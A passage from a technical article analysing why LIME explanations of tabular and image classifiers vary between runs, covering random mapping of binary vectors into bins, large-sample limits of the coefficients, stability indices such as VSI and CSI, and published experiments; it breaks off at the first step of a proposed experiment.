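| Explained value's bin | Expected coefficient | Variance from the bin | Variance from the value | Standard deviation of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −0.7 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
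| 2 to 7 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.099 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.057 |

Although the standard deviations are similar, a reader would draw the same conclusion from every run only in the first case, where the values vary by 0.065 around −0.7. When they vary by 0.099 around −0.1, the conclusion changes between runs.

If an experimenter saved the bins from one run and redrew only the values, the standard deviation for the explained value 4 would fall from 0.099 to 0.069. The coefficients would scatter around a centre that depends on the saved bins. For example, if 27 of the 50 zeros received the upper bin, the centre would be 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14.

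The choice of bin matters much more when the output rises steadily with the feature. Suppose the training values are evenly spread over four equal bins, and a 0 maps with equal probability to any of the three bins that don't contain the explained value. If the explained value lies in an end bin, the choice of bin contributes 8 times as much variance as the uniform draw inside the bin. If it lies in a middle bin, the choice contributes about 19 times as much. Redrawing the values while keeping the bins fixed would therefore miss about 90% or more of the variance behind the zeros.

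### What makes the effect large

A decision boundary that crosses a bin makes the output depend on where in the bin the value lands. For a black box that outputs only 0 or 1, the variance $p(1-p)$ is highest when half the draws fall on each side of the boundary. Moving the bin edge in the first example from 7 to 5 would put the boundary between two bins. Every 1 would then give the output 0, but a 0 could still map back to either the lowest or the highest bin, which have different outputs. The expected coefficient would become −0.5, and its standard deviation with 50 samples of each digit would still be 0.071. With only two bins, below 5 and 5 and above, the coefficient would be −1 in every run.

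Wide bins have a similar effect even without a sharp boundary. If the output rises with slope $a$ and the draw is uniform over a bin of width $w$, the output has variance $a^2w^2/12$, so doubling the width quadruples the variance. Quartile bins are often widest at the ends. In a table of incomes, the top quarter of the rows might extend from $90,000 to $2 million. LIME draws from a bell-shaped distribution, which makes the extreme values less likely, but a few very high incomes also widen that distribution. This bin affects the explanation of every row with a middle income, because a 0 for such a row can mean that the income falls in the top bin. Sokol and Flach suggest using only intervals with limits on both sides, so that unusual rows do not bias the explanation.

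Narrower bins also leave fewer samples with a 1, which can increase the variance of a coefficient. If the output variance is the same for all vectors, the coefficient's variance is proportional to $1/\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)$, where $q$ is the share of samples with a 1. Going from quartiles to deciles lowers $q$ from 25% to 10% and roughly doubles this factor. Deciles therefore reduce the coefficient's variance only if they cut the output variance by more than about half.

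Under the $1/n$ rule, explanations vary more from run to run when they use fewer samples, and users with a slow or expensive black box may choose fewer than LIME's default of 5,000.

Adding features makes every coefficient noisier, because each query redraws the values of all features. If the output is a sum of separate contributions, $s^2(z')$ is the sum of their variances. With ten features that contribute equally, each coefficient therefore has about ten times the draw variance it would have if its feature were the only one, although the coefficient itself is no larger. Features that the black box ignores also get noisy coefficients. If one were added to the two-feature example, its coefficient would have an expected value of zero but the same standard deviation, 0.068, as the coefficients of the features that matter.

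With many features, strong proximity weighting can increase the variation between runs by concentrating the fit on a few samples. Weights have no effect in the one-feature example, because all samples with the same digit have the same weight. With ten features, quartile bins and 5,000 samples, and if the output variance is the same for all vectors, LIME's default weights differ so little that the draw causes about as much variation as in an unweighted fit to more than 4,900 samples. If each mismatch instead divided a sample's weight by four, the draw would cause as much variation as in an unweighted fit to about 96 samples.

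*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses an extreme case, image explanations with a kernel width of 0.25. For a picture with 20 segments, covering one segment reduces a sample's weight to about $10^{-7}$, and covering half of them reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. Only about 2 in 100,000 random samples have at most one covered segment. Nearly all samples therefore have negligible weight, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

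These figures are based on a distance that grows with the number of covered segments. LIME's documented default for images is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. By that measure, a half-covered picture is only 0.29 from the original and keeps at least a quarter of the full weight. Tan and colleagues' calculation is therefore better evidence about very narrow weighting than about LIME's default settings.

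*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) suggests more generally that features and weighting matter even without a random backward mapping. It proves that a sample size proportional to $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to bring the coefficients close to their limit, where $d$ is the number of segments and $\nu$ the kernel width. Doubling the number of segments multiplies this sample size by at least 128. This is a worst-case guarantee, so many fewer samples may be enough in practice. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a similar result for tabular data.

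### From small changes to different lists of features

Most explanations show only a few features, so even a small change in a coefficient can add a feature to the list or remove one.

Suppose either of two features could take the last place on a list. Their expected coefficients are 0.12 and 0.10, and each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The weaker feature takes the place in 24% of runs, so two runs pick different features 36% of the time. Four times as many samples would reduce this to about 14%. If the expected coefficients were exactly equal, the two runs would disagree half the time regardless of the number of samples.

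Lasso selection has the same sensitivity. A common algorithm for it starts with no features and adds the one that correlates most strongly with the outputs. It increases that feature's coefficient until another feature correlates equally strongly with the remaining error, then adds that feature and repeats the process. LIME can stop after the first $K$ features. Random draws change the estimated correlations that determine which feature is added at each step.

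Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, analyse the contest between the two leading candidates. If their true correlations with the remaining error are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the estimated gap in a large sample follows approximately

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(c_1-c_2,\;\frac vn\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions in a single sample. The order is likely to flip when the true gap is not much larger than $\sqrt{v/n}$. A random backward mapping increases $v$, because it adds variation to the outputs from which the algorithm computes both correlations.

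One test of this effect used a formula with five inputs, at a point where the second and third most influential inputs were nearly tied, as were the fourth and fifth. LIME was run 20 times with 1,000 samples, and the selected features were compared by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.82 for the top two features and 0.79 for the top four. It was 1 for the top one, three and five, where the near-ties don't affect which features are included.

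When LIME chooses from a long list of features, many of them have nearly equal scores. Zhou and colleagues also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. With 1,000 samples, the average index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs typically shared only one or two of the five. These experiments measure the combined effect of the sampled vectors and the random draws that map them back to the input, so they do not show how much the backward mapping contributed.

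Some of the selected features may have no influence. Among 600 features with an expected coefficient of zero and independent, normally distributed errors, at least one coefficient will be more than three standard deviations from zero in about 80% of runs. The feature with the largest coefficient will usually differ from run to run. Zhou and colleagues note that lasso tends to select such false discoveries early, which adds to the instability from random sampling.

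LIME no longer uses lasso by default. According to its documentation, it adds features one at a time by forward selection if the user asks for six or fewer. For longer lists, it fits all features and keeps those with the largest weights. Both methods rank features by noisy estimates, so the default settings can also produce a different list from run to run when features are nearly tied.

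## Does the problem disappear with enough samples?

Using more samples makes repeated explanations more consistent, but not necessarily more faithful to the black box. The coefficients converge to fixed values, which are differences between averages of the black box's output over whole bins. If the output varies within a bin, the surrogate will still be wrong about many of the rows in that bin, no matter how many samples it uses.

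### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the large-sample limit of LIME's default method for tabular data. They consider $d$ numerical features, each divided into $p$ equally likely bins. A sample that falls outside the explained row's bin in $k$ features gets the weight $\pi=e^{-k/(2\nu^2)}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width.

The theorem has three assumptions. The black box's output must be bounded, which is always true of a probability. The surrogate must be fitted by weighted least squares without a ridge penalty or feature selection. The explained row must lie inside the range the bins cover, so the theorem does not apply to a row more extreme than anything in the training data.

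Let $c=\frac1p+\bigl(1-\frac1p\bigr)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, which is the average factor that one feature contributes to a sample's weight. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j=\frac{pc}{c^{d}\,(pc-1)}\Bigl(pc\;\mathbb E[\pi z'_j f(x)]-\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]\Bigr).$$

The formula is easier to read after some rearrangement. Because the weights are a product of one factor per feature, it equals

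$$\beta_j=\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)\mid z'_j=1]-\mathbb E_\pi[f(x)\mid z'_j=0],$$

where $\mathbb E_\pi$ is an average in which each sample counts in proportion to its weight. The coefficient is the weighted average output inside the explained row's bin minus the weighted average output outside it. With equal weights, this is the simpler formula given earlier for tabular LIME.

In the limit of infinitely many samples, a feature that the black box ignores gets a coefficient of exactly zero, so the spurious features that appear in runs with few samples vanish. If the black box adds up separate contributions from its features, each coefficient in this limit depends only on its own feature's contribution.

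The formula doesn't use the explained row's exact values, so every row in a cell has the same limiting explanation. The surrogate also gives all these rows the same output, which must be wrong for some of them unless the black box is constant over the cell.

### How many samples are enough?

The theorem also gives a number of samples $n$ that guarantees, with probability at least $1-\eta$, that the whole vector of coefficients is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its limit. If the output never exceeds $C$ in absolute value, the larger of the two conditions on $n$ is, in ordinary settings,

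$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2^{15}\,C^2\,d^7p^8\,e^{2/\nu^2}\log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator corresponds to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but the other factors make the bound too large to use as a guide. For ten features, quartile bins, the default width, $C=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the bound is about $1.5\times10^{20}$ samples.

LIME's default of 5,000 samples is usually enough for this accuracy. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are nearly equal, each of the ten coefficients has a standard deviation of roughly 0.016 or less. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on linear functions of 10 and 20 features. The average coefficients matched the formula.

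Other guarantees also differ widely because they give sample sizes that are sufficient but not necessary. A bound by Tan and colleagues for LIME with uniformly sampled binary vectors contains the factor $2^{4d}$, which is about $10^{12}$ for $d = 10$ features. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) proposes choosing each query where the current coefficient estimates are most uncertain. Its bound grows only linearly with the number of features, but still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

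### The error that remains

In the one-feature example, the black box outputs 1 for values of 5 and above, and the explained value, 4, lies in the bin from 2 to 7. As the number of samples grows, the surrogate's output approaches 0.4 when the interpretable feature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0. For the explained input this feature is 1, so the surrogate still outputs 0.4 with a million samples, whereas the black box outputs 0.

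The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[(m(z')-g(z'))^2\bigr]}_{\text{misfit}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[s^2(z')\bigr]}_{\text{spread behind each vector}}.$$

As before, $m(z')$ and $s^2(z')$ are the mean and variance of the output over all the draws for a vector. In this example the misfit is zero, because a line passes through both means. The spread $s^2(z')$ is 0.24 for a 1 and 0.25 for a 0, so with equal numbers of 1s and 0s in the samples, the average squared error cannot fall below 0.245. Always predicting 0.45 would give an error of 0.2475. The surrogate therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the output.

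No other surrogate could do better with the same binary vectors. Even a neural network would have to give one output for each vector, and the best output is the average. The variance $s^2(z')$ therefore adds to the surrogate's error no matter how many samples are taken, although its effect on the coefficients is divided by the number of samples, so the instability fades.

The loss of soundness is clearest if the explained value moves from 4 to 6. The black box's output rises from 0 to 1, but the coefficient stays at −0.1. A reader would conclude that lying between 2 and 7 slightly lowers the output at 6, where the output is at its maximum.

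One could constrain the surrogate to output the correct value at the explained input. For the value 4, the surrogate must then output 0 when the interpretable feature is 1, which makes the coefficient −0.5. For the value 6, the coefficient becomes +0.5. The two inputs now have different explanations, but the average squared error rises from 0.245 to 0.325 for the value 4 and to 0.425 for the value 6, because fitting one row exactly worsens the fit for others in the same bin.

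### A linear black box can lose its coefficients

Bins can cause errors even when the black box is as simple as the surrogate. Suppose the output is linear and feature $j$ has slope $\lambda_j$. Garreau and von Luxburg show that

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\left(\mu_{j,e}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\ne e}\mu_{j,b}\right),$$

where $\mu_{j,b}$ is the mean of the values drawn in bin $b$ and $e$ is the explained row's bin. The coefficient is the slope multiplied by the distance between the explained bin's mean and the average mean of the other bins.

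For a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, four equal bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A row in the top bin gets a coefficient of $10\lambda_j$, a row just above zero gets $3.3\lambda_j$, and a row just below zero gets $-3.3\lambda_j$, although a small increase in the feature changes the black box's output by the same amount for all three.

With five bins, the middle bin's mean is zero, and so is the average of the other bins. Every row in the middle bin then gets a coefficient of zero, however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear function of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

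The kernel width can also change the limit, though not for linear functions. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regression model of wine quality, one coefficient changed sign as they widened the kernel. Their earlier paper used a slightly different weighting, under which the width mattered even for a linear function. The limiting coefficients for $10x_1-10x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, and changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation.

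### How the choice of sampled rows changes the coefficients

Sokol and Flach derived their result that the coefficients depend only on counts and averages by solving ordinary least squares exactly for two features and any given set of sampled rows. Let $w_{ab}$ be the number of rows with the vector $(a,b)$. The solution is the surrogate $\theta_0+\theta_1z'_1+\theta_2z'_2$ that satisfies three equations:

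$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_0+s_1\theta_1+s_2\theta_2&=\bar y,\\
\theta_0+\theta_1+r_1\theta_2&=\bar y_1,\\
\theta_0+r_2\theta_1+\theta_2&=\bar y_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the black box's average output over all the rows, and $\bar y_j$ is its average over rows with a 1 for feature $j$. The share of all rows with a 1 for feature $j$ is $s_j$. The two ratios are

$$r_1=\frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}},\qquad r_2=\frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}.$$

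Each equation requires the surrogate's average over one group of rows to equal the black box's average over the same group. The shape of the black box's decision boundary inside a group therefore affects the surrogate only through that average.

Sokol and Flach illustrate this with 24 evenly spaced points and two grids. The first grid does not depend on the black box and has three columns and two rows, with four points in each cell. The second has four columns and two rows, and its edges follow the decision boundary. The counts for the explained cell they choose are as follows.

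| Grid | Explained cell, $w_{11}$ | Rest of its column, $w_{10}$ | Rest of its row, $w_{01}$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second, with six points added | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The six extra points go into the explained cell's column, three in each of its cells. The ratios then match those of the first grid. In a surrogate without an intercept, the first equation and $\theta_0$ drop out, and both grids give

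$$\theta_1=1.2\,\bar y_1-0.6\,\bar y_2,\qquad \theta_2=1.2\,\bar y_2-0.4\,\bar y_1.$$

If the column and row averages match too, the explanations are identical, even though only one grid follows the boundary. With an intercept, the shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ also match after the addition, at 1/3 and 1/2, but the explanations agree only if the overall average also matches.

Adding points can change an explanation even if the averages stay the same. If the column average is 0.5 and the row average is 0.25, the second grid without an intercept gives coefficients of 0.41 and 0.18 before the points are added and 0.45 and 0.10 afterward. The second feature's apparent influence falls by almost half, although the black box has not changed.

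Moving a point changes the averages instead. If a point in the first grid lies in the column but outside the explained cell, and it moves across the decision boundary without leaving its cell, its label changes from 0 to 1 and the column average rises by one eighth. The first coefficient then rises by 0.15, and the second falls by 0.05 even though no output in its row has changed.

Collecting more samples does not prevent this kind of manipulation if the same rule generates them. In the one-feature example, suppose someone splits the bin from 0 to 2 at the value 1, and the sampler still picks every bin with equal probability. The black box outputs 0 on both sides of the new edge. But two of the three bins that an interpretable 0 can map to now give an output of 0, so the average output for an interpretable 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The coefficient changes from −0.1 to +0.07 and stays there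 even with infinitely many samples.

This weakens Sokol and Flach's conclusion that the bin edges around the explained row matter most. Edges elsewhere also matter if they change how often the sampler draws from each region. They would not matter in this way if the sampler picked each bin in proportion to its share of the training rows, because splitting a bin would also split its probability.

### Three different faults

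Explanations of tabular data can be poor because the backward mapping is random, because merging cells loses information, or because the linear surrogate is too simple for the black box. The two-feature example, in which the black box outputs 1 only if both values are at least 5, shows how much each cause contributes.

| Source of error | Average squared error | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
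| A linear surrogate cannot represent "both" | 0.0256 | None |
| A 0 merges two bins | 0.0212 | None |
| A bin merges different values | 0.0684 | None |
| Random errors in the coefficients, 100 samples | about 0.0035 | Falls to about 0.00007 with 5,000 |

The random backward mapping causes most of the random error in the last line, which is a small part of the total even with only 100 samples. Most of the error comes from merging, and the largest part is the loss inside the bins.

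Each fault has a different remedy. Adding the product $z'_1z'_2$ to the surrogate would remove the 0.0256, because the surrogate could then match the average for every vector. Giving each bin its own position in the vector would recover what binarisation loses. Recovering the rest would take narrower bins, or bin edges placed where the black box's output changes.

The random draw is hard to separate from merging, because it happens only when several rows share a vector. But removing the randomness does not restore the information lost in merging. In the one-feature example, if a 1 always mapped to 4 and a 0 to 8.5, every run would give a coefficient of −1 and fit both queried inputs perfectly. The surrogate would still give 0 for the input 6, where the black box gives 1.

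*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, without discretisation, LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear black box exactly in the large-sample limit. With five bins, LIME can give the same kind of black box coefficients of zero. A linear surrogate can fit a linear function, and the random draws average out, so merging values into bins must cause the error.

The third fault appears on its own in text data. Each vector maps back to only one sentence, but the surrogate for the toy food review still reproduced only two thirds of the variation, because "good" and "not" interact. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the large-sample coefficients for text and finds that they are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. Convergence is therefore harmless when the surrogate suits the black box and the interpretable description loses no information.

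Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also study inputs that are already lists of yes-or-no features. Their method forces the surrogate to reproduce the black box's output at the explained input. They measure relevance error, which is how far the black box's output differs from its output at the explained input, among inputs that the surrogate scores the same. Their method had consistently lower relevance error than LIME as the number of samples varied. No random backward mapping was involved, so the difference comes from what each method fits.

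A more flexible surrogate can reduce the misfit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared its non-linear method with LIME on several data sets, using naive Bayes, random forest and neural network classifiers, and found significantly lower local error in every case. But if a flexible surrogate is fitted to ones and zeros, its error still cannot fall below the average of $s^2(z')$.

Run-to-run noise can also hide a loss of information. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from US census data. Patel gave the forest the midpoint of an age range instead of each person's exact age, and turned off LIME's own binning. In four of six versions, the change in LIME's coefficient for age was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. The $R^2$ hardly changed. Someone who looked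 only at these numbers could miss that the forest no longer received exact ages.

### Is an average over a bin a sound explanation?

One defense of tabular LIME is that it describes a range, such as "income between $20,000 and $60,000", rather than a single row. If the reader wants to know about the range, a converged coefficient is correct, and the variation inside the bin is not an error.

This defence works well when the black box gives nearly the same output throughout the bin. In the one-feature example, the explained value 8 is in the bin from 7 to 10, where the output is always 1. The output averages 0.2 elsewhere, so the coefficient of 0.8 is true of both the bin and the explained input. For the value 4, the average output of 0.4 is true of the bin, but no value in the bin gives that output.

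A user can check this with little computation by drawing rows from the explained cell and comparing their outputs with the output for the explained row. If they differ widely, the explanation describes the group and should not be presented as the reason for one person's prediction. The check does not cover values outside the cell, where low and high values may have opposite effects. In the one-feature example, values below the bin give 0 and values above it give 1. The coefficient of −0.1 is a correct comparison with their average, but it does not show whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output.

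The group is also larger than the explained cell, because the coefficient for income averages over all sampled rows in that income range, whatever their age or other features. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a large coefficient even for rows far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, because those rows were in the same bin as the bump for that feature. The coefficient was correct for the bin as a whole but misleading as a local explanation.

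Finally, the average depends on which rows the sampler creates. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring the dependence between features. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested several samplers on 250 predictions from the same census data. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's rows, compared with 10.1% of real rows it had not seen and 4.2% of rows from a sampler that kept the features together. LIME's top-ranked feature differed from that sampler's in 90% of cases.

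Ignoring dependence is probably not the main reason for this difference. When the experimenters shuffled each feature separately, which also breaks the links between features, the detector flagged only 4.8% of the rows and the coefficients changed much less. LIME's sampler also differs in how it constructs values and how widely it spreads them, and the experiment does not separate these causes. An average over LIME's rows can be far from an average over people like those in the data, so a converged coefficient may not answer even the question about the bin.

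## How much of the instability measured in experiments comes from this source?

No published experiment has measured how much of the instability comes from this random mapping. The usual stability test, as *OptiLIME* describes it, repeats LIME under the same conditions and compares the results. On a binned table, each repetition draws both new binary vectors and new rows of original feature values to match them, so either could cause the differences. Some well-known measurements are even less informative because they used text or unbinned tables, where LIME doesn't randomly draw numbers from bins.

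### The experiment behind the original claim

Sokol and colleagues call the draw within bins "the unidentified source of randomness" in results that Zhang, Song and colleagues reported in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They give no measurement to support this, but it can be tested against those experiments. If the draw is the main cause, explanations should vary most on binned tables.

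Zhang and colleagues ran LIME many times on the same input and counted how often it selected each feature. They used synthetic tables, newsgroup posts and criminal-justice records.

The larger synthetic table had eight features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A known decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three of the features determined the label. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model (both combine many decision trees), picked one point in each region, and ran LIME 100 times on each point, keeping three features per run. Different runs selected different features. In several regions, LIME also favoured the features that defined the regions over the three that determined the label there.

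LIME probably did not bin these tables. Zhang and colleagues do not state the setting, but they write that LIME sampled from a normal distribution around the explained point, with a width σ computed from the training data. Sokol and colleagues describe this as the sampler LIME uses when binning is off. When binning is on, LIME draws a bin and then a value inside it, so there is no such σ to adjust. But when Zhang and colleagues reduced σ to a tenth for one point, LIME's selection changed to include the three features that mattered there.

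Without bins, LIME fits the surrogate to the same numbers it sends to the black box, so it needs no backward mapping. Runs still differ because a straight-line fit to a function with steps depends on where the samples fall.

For text, the mapping is deterministic, but explanations still varied. Zhang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers to tell apart posts from two newsgroups, and ran LIME 100 times on each of several posts. For one post about encryption, LIME selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For posts from the newsgroups on atheism and Christianity, LIME selected six words, but which six changed between runs. The random choice of which words to delete must have caused this variation.

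The criminal-justice records come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate its scores from numerical and categorical features, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features. This was the only experiment in which LIME could have drawn values at random within bins, which it would have done if it used its default bins, and it gave the most stable lists. The coefficients could still have varied between runs, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare them for these defendants, but the results give no evidence that the draw within bins caused instability.

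The attribution therefore does not fit the cited paper. Sokol and colleagues may have had other experiments in mind, since they cite the paper under a different title, presumably from an earlier version. They also criticise Laugel and colleagues for testing LIME with binning disabled, which Zhang and colleagues seem to have done too with their synthetic tables. This does not affect the argument that a random draw must add variance on binned tables, but it removes what looked like experimental evidence for the size of the effect.

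### Two stability indices

Visani and colleagues summarise repeated runs in two percentages. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the lists of selected features. If runs $a$ and $b$ select the sets $F_a$ and $F_b$, each with $p$ features, the index is the average over all pairs of runs of

$$\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares each feature's coefficients across runs. A formula for weighted ridge regression gives each coefficient a 95% confidence interval. The index is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over features.

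The VSI stays above zero even when features are selected at random. Visani and colleagues kept seven of 20 features. Two random lists of seven share 2.45 features on average, which gives a VSI of 35%.

They applied the indices to loan data from several Italian financial institutions, covering 56,311 borrowers, 3% of them bad payers. They ran LIME ten times at each of two settings to explain why a gradient-boosted model classified one borrower as a good payer. The explanations were highly stable at one setting but very different from run to run at the other, which had a badly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty.

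These results also concern LIME without bins. Visani and colleagues describe a version that draws each feature from a normal distribution, standardises the numbers and fits the surrogate to them directly. They interpret its coefficients as slopes, which could tell a borrower how many points a higher income would add to a credit score. They changed only the weighting and the penalty between the two settings, so the difference in results reflects how much those choices matter.

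Even on binned tables, the CSI would be a poor measure of the effect of a random backward mapping. The random draw spreads the coefficients, but it also increases the surrogate's errors, which widens the intervals computed from them. If the intervals have the right width, two of them fail to overlap only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. This happens in about 0.6% of pairs, so the CSI is about 99% however noisy the coefficients are. In the one-feature example with the explained value 4, the coefficient had the wrong sign in 13% of runs, and the CSI would still be about 99%.

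Low CSI values arise when the intervals are too narrow. The formula treats a sample with a low weight as a noisy measurement, but in LIME a low weight only means that the sample is far from the explained row. The more the weights differ, the more the formula underestimates the scatter. With ten features in quartile bins, if each mismatch divides a sample's weight by four and the output variance is the same for all vectors, the intervals have about an eighth of the correct width and only about a quarter of the pairs overlap. The CSI is therefore more sensitive to the weighting than to the noise, which fits how Visani and colleagues produced their unstable example.

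*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses these indices in the closest thing to a direct comparison of LIME with and without bins. It compares the version of LIME in its own open-source collection of explanation methods with the official one. The data were 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 numerical features, and the black box was a neural network with three hidden layers.

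| Version of LIME | CSI |
|---|---|
| Official, with bins | 65% |
| Official, without bins | 63% |
| TrustyAI's own | 72% |

The VSI did not differ noticeably between the three. If the draw within bins added much instability, we would expect the version with bins to do worse, but it did slightly better.

This is weak evidence against a large effect, for two reasons. Turning off the bins removes the random draw, but it also changes which rows LIME samples, how it weights them and what a coefficient means, and any of these changes could offset the effect of removing the draw. The CSI is also the wrong measure, as the calculation above shows. With LIME's nearly equal default weights for binned tables, intervals of the right width would give a CSI of about 99%, so a value of 65% suggests that something other than ordinary sampling noise lowered it.

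### A noise floor for LIME

Patel's census experiment gave a random forest the midpoint of an age range instead of a person's exact age. It also measured how much LIME's explanations vary between reruns. This variation is a noise floor, so any smaller change could go unnoticed.

Patel trained the forest on data from 32,561 people, using four numerical and eight categorical features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then kept it fixed. The experiments used three, five or ten age bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

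Besides LIME, Patel used KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution to a prediction across many combinations of present and absent features. Patel explained the same 120 predictions in every condition, including two extra ones, using five random seeds for LIME and three for KernelSHAP. This produced 5,400 LIME explanations, each using 5,000 samples, and 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations.

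Two LIME runs on the same person and forest typically gave coefficients for age that differed by 0.0022. This difference was 0.44% of the sum of all the coefficients' absolute values, about five times KernelSHAP's 0.09%. The rank correlation between feature importances in two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

The next table gives the median change in the score for age as a multiple of each method's noise floor, and the median $R^2$ of LIME's surrogates.

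| Bins for age | KernelSHAP, change relative to noise | LIME, change relative to noise | LIME's $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.545 |
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 0.544 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.543 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.544 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.544 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.544 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.545 |

Binning age can have an effect even when the value is below 1. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both explanations had the same random samples, whereas the noise floor compares different seeds. Someone who ran LIME once before and once after binning could not distinguish a change with a ratio of 0.59 from the variation between ordinary reruns.

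Three equal-width bins replaced every age under 41.3 with 29.2. LIME's coefficient for age moved by more than three times its noise, but $R^2$ fell by only 0.001. $R^2$ measures how well the surrogate fits the outputs using all twelve features together, so one feature's coefficient can change a good deal without affecting it. The forest's accuracy was also a poor warning of changes in the explanation. The same bins changed the predicted class for 5.8% of the people, but 94% had a large change in KernelSHAP's score for age with no change of class.

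LIME's noise floor was measured carefully, but it combines instability from the backward mapping with instability from ordinary sampling, in unknown proportions. Patel turned off LIME's bins in the main experiment because they would have binned age in the control condition too. The four numerical features therefore had no backward mapping. For the eight categorical features, a 0 could still stand for any of the other categories, so one had to be chosen at random.

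KernelSHAP has less of this problem because it maps each binary vector to 40 rows, filled in with values from 40 people in the training data, and averages the forest's outputs. If those 40 people stay the same between reruns, only the choice of vectors is random. This could be one reason for its lower noise, but KernelSHAP also used as many as 60,000 queries per explanation, compared with LIME's 5,000, and it estimates a different quantity.

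Patel also ran LIME with its default bins, which produced another 3,240 explanations, but reports only $R^2$ for them. It was about 0.62, compared with 0.545 without bins, so binning did not lower the measured fidelity here even though it discards information. The two values come from different samples of rows and different surrogates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the bins. A noise floor for the binned runs would show whether LIME is less stable with its default bins than without them.

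### Random fill colours

Sokol and Flach compared fill colours by measuring how well each one removes information, and found that redrawn colours gave nearly the same error curves as fixed ones. This does not directly test how a random backward mapping affects the stability of explanations, because they never fitted a surrogate or compared two explanations.

The measure they used could not have detected the instability. For each covered picture, they computed the squared difference between the original probability $y$ of the top class and its probability after covering. If $m$ is the average probability over all possible random colours for one pattern of covered segments, and $s^2$ is the variance, the expected squared difference is

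$$(y-m)^2+s^2.$$

The average squared difference from the original probability is the same whether the program draws a colour once for each picture or again for each variation. Suppose the original probability is 0.8, and two equally likely colours lower it to 0.6 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.36, so the average over many pictures is 0.20 with either procedure. Repeating a query always gives the same answer if the colour is fixed, but can give either 0.6 or 0.2 if the colour is redrawn. Because the averages match, the curves for fixed and redrawn random colours had to agree, up to sampling error, even if the colour greatly affected each prediction.

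Researchers could measure stability with the same pictures and network by making a small change to the experiment. They would keep the same segments covered, redraw the colours many times, and record the variance of the network's output instead of its average distance from the original.

### How to isolate the backward mapping

No study appears to have held the sampled binary vectors fixed and redrawn only the rows behind them. *S-LIME*'s repeated runs varied both, and *Regional Explanations* attributes LIME's irreproducibility to the generation of synthetic samples as a whole. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which studies classifiers of electrical power disturbances, comes close. It uses the law of total variance to divide the variation in explanations into a part from uncertainty about the model and a part from the explainer. For LIME,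 however, it runs the explainer only once on each sampled version of the model, which measures only the total variation. Repeated runs on each version would separate the two parts, but the explainer's part would still combine variation from the choice of vectors with variation from mapping them back to the original input.

An experiment that isolates the backward mapping for one explained row could work as follows.

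1. Fix the black box, the bins, the number of samples, the kernel width and the ridge penalty. Turn off feature selection, so that every surrogate uses the same features.
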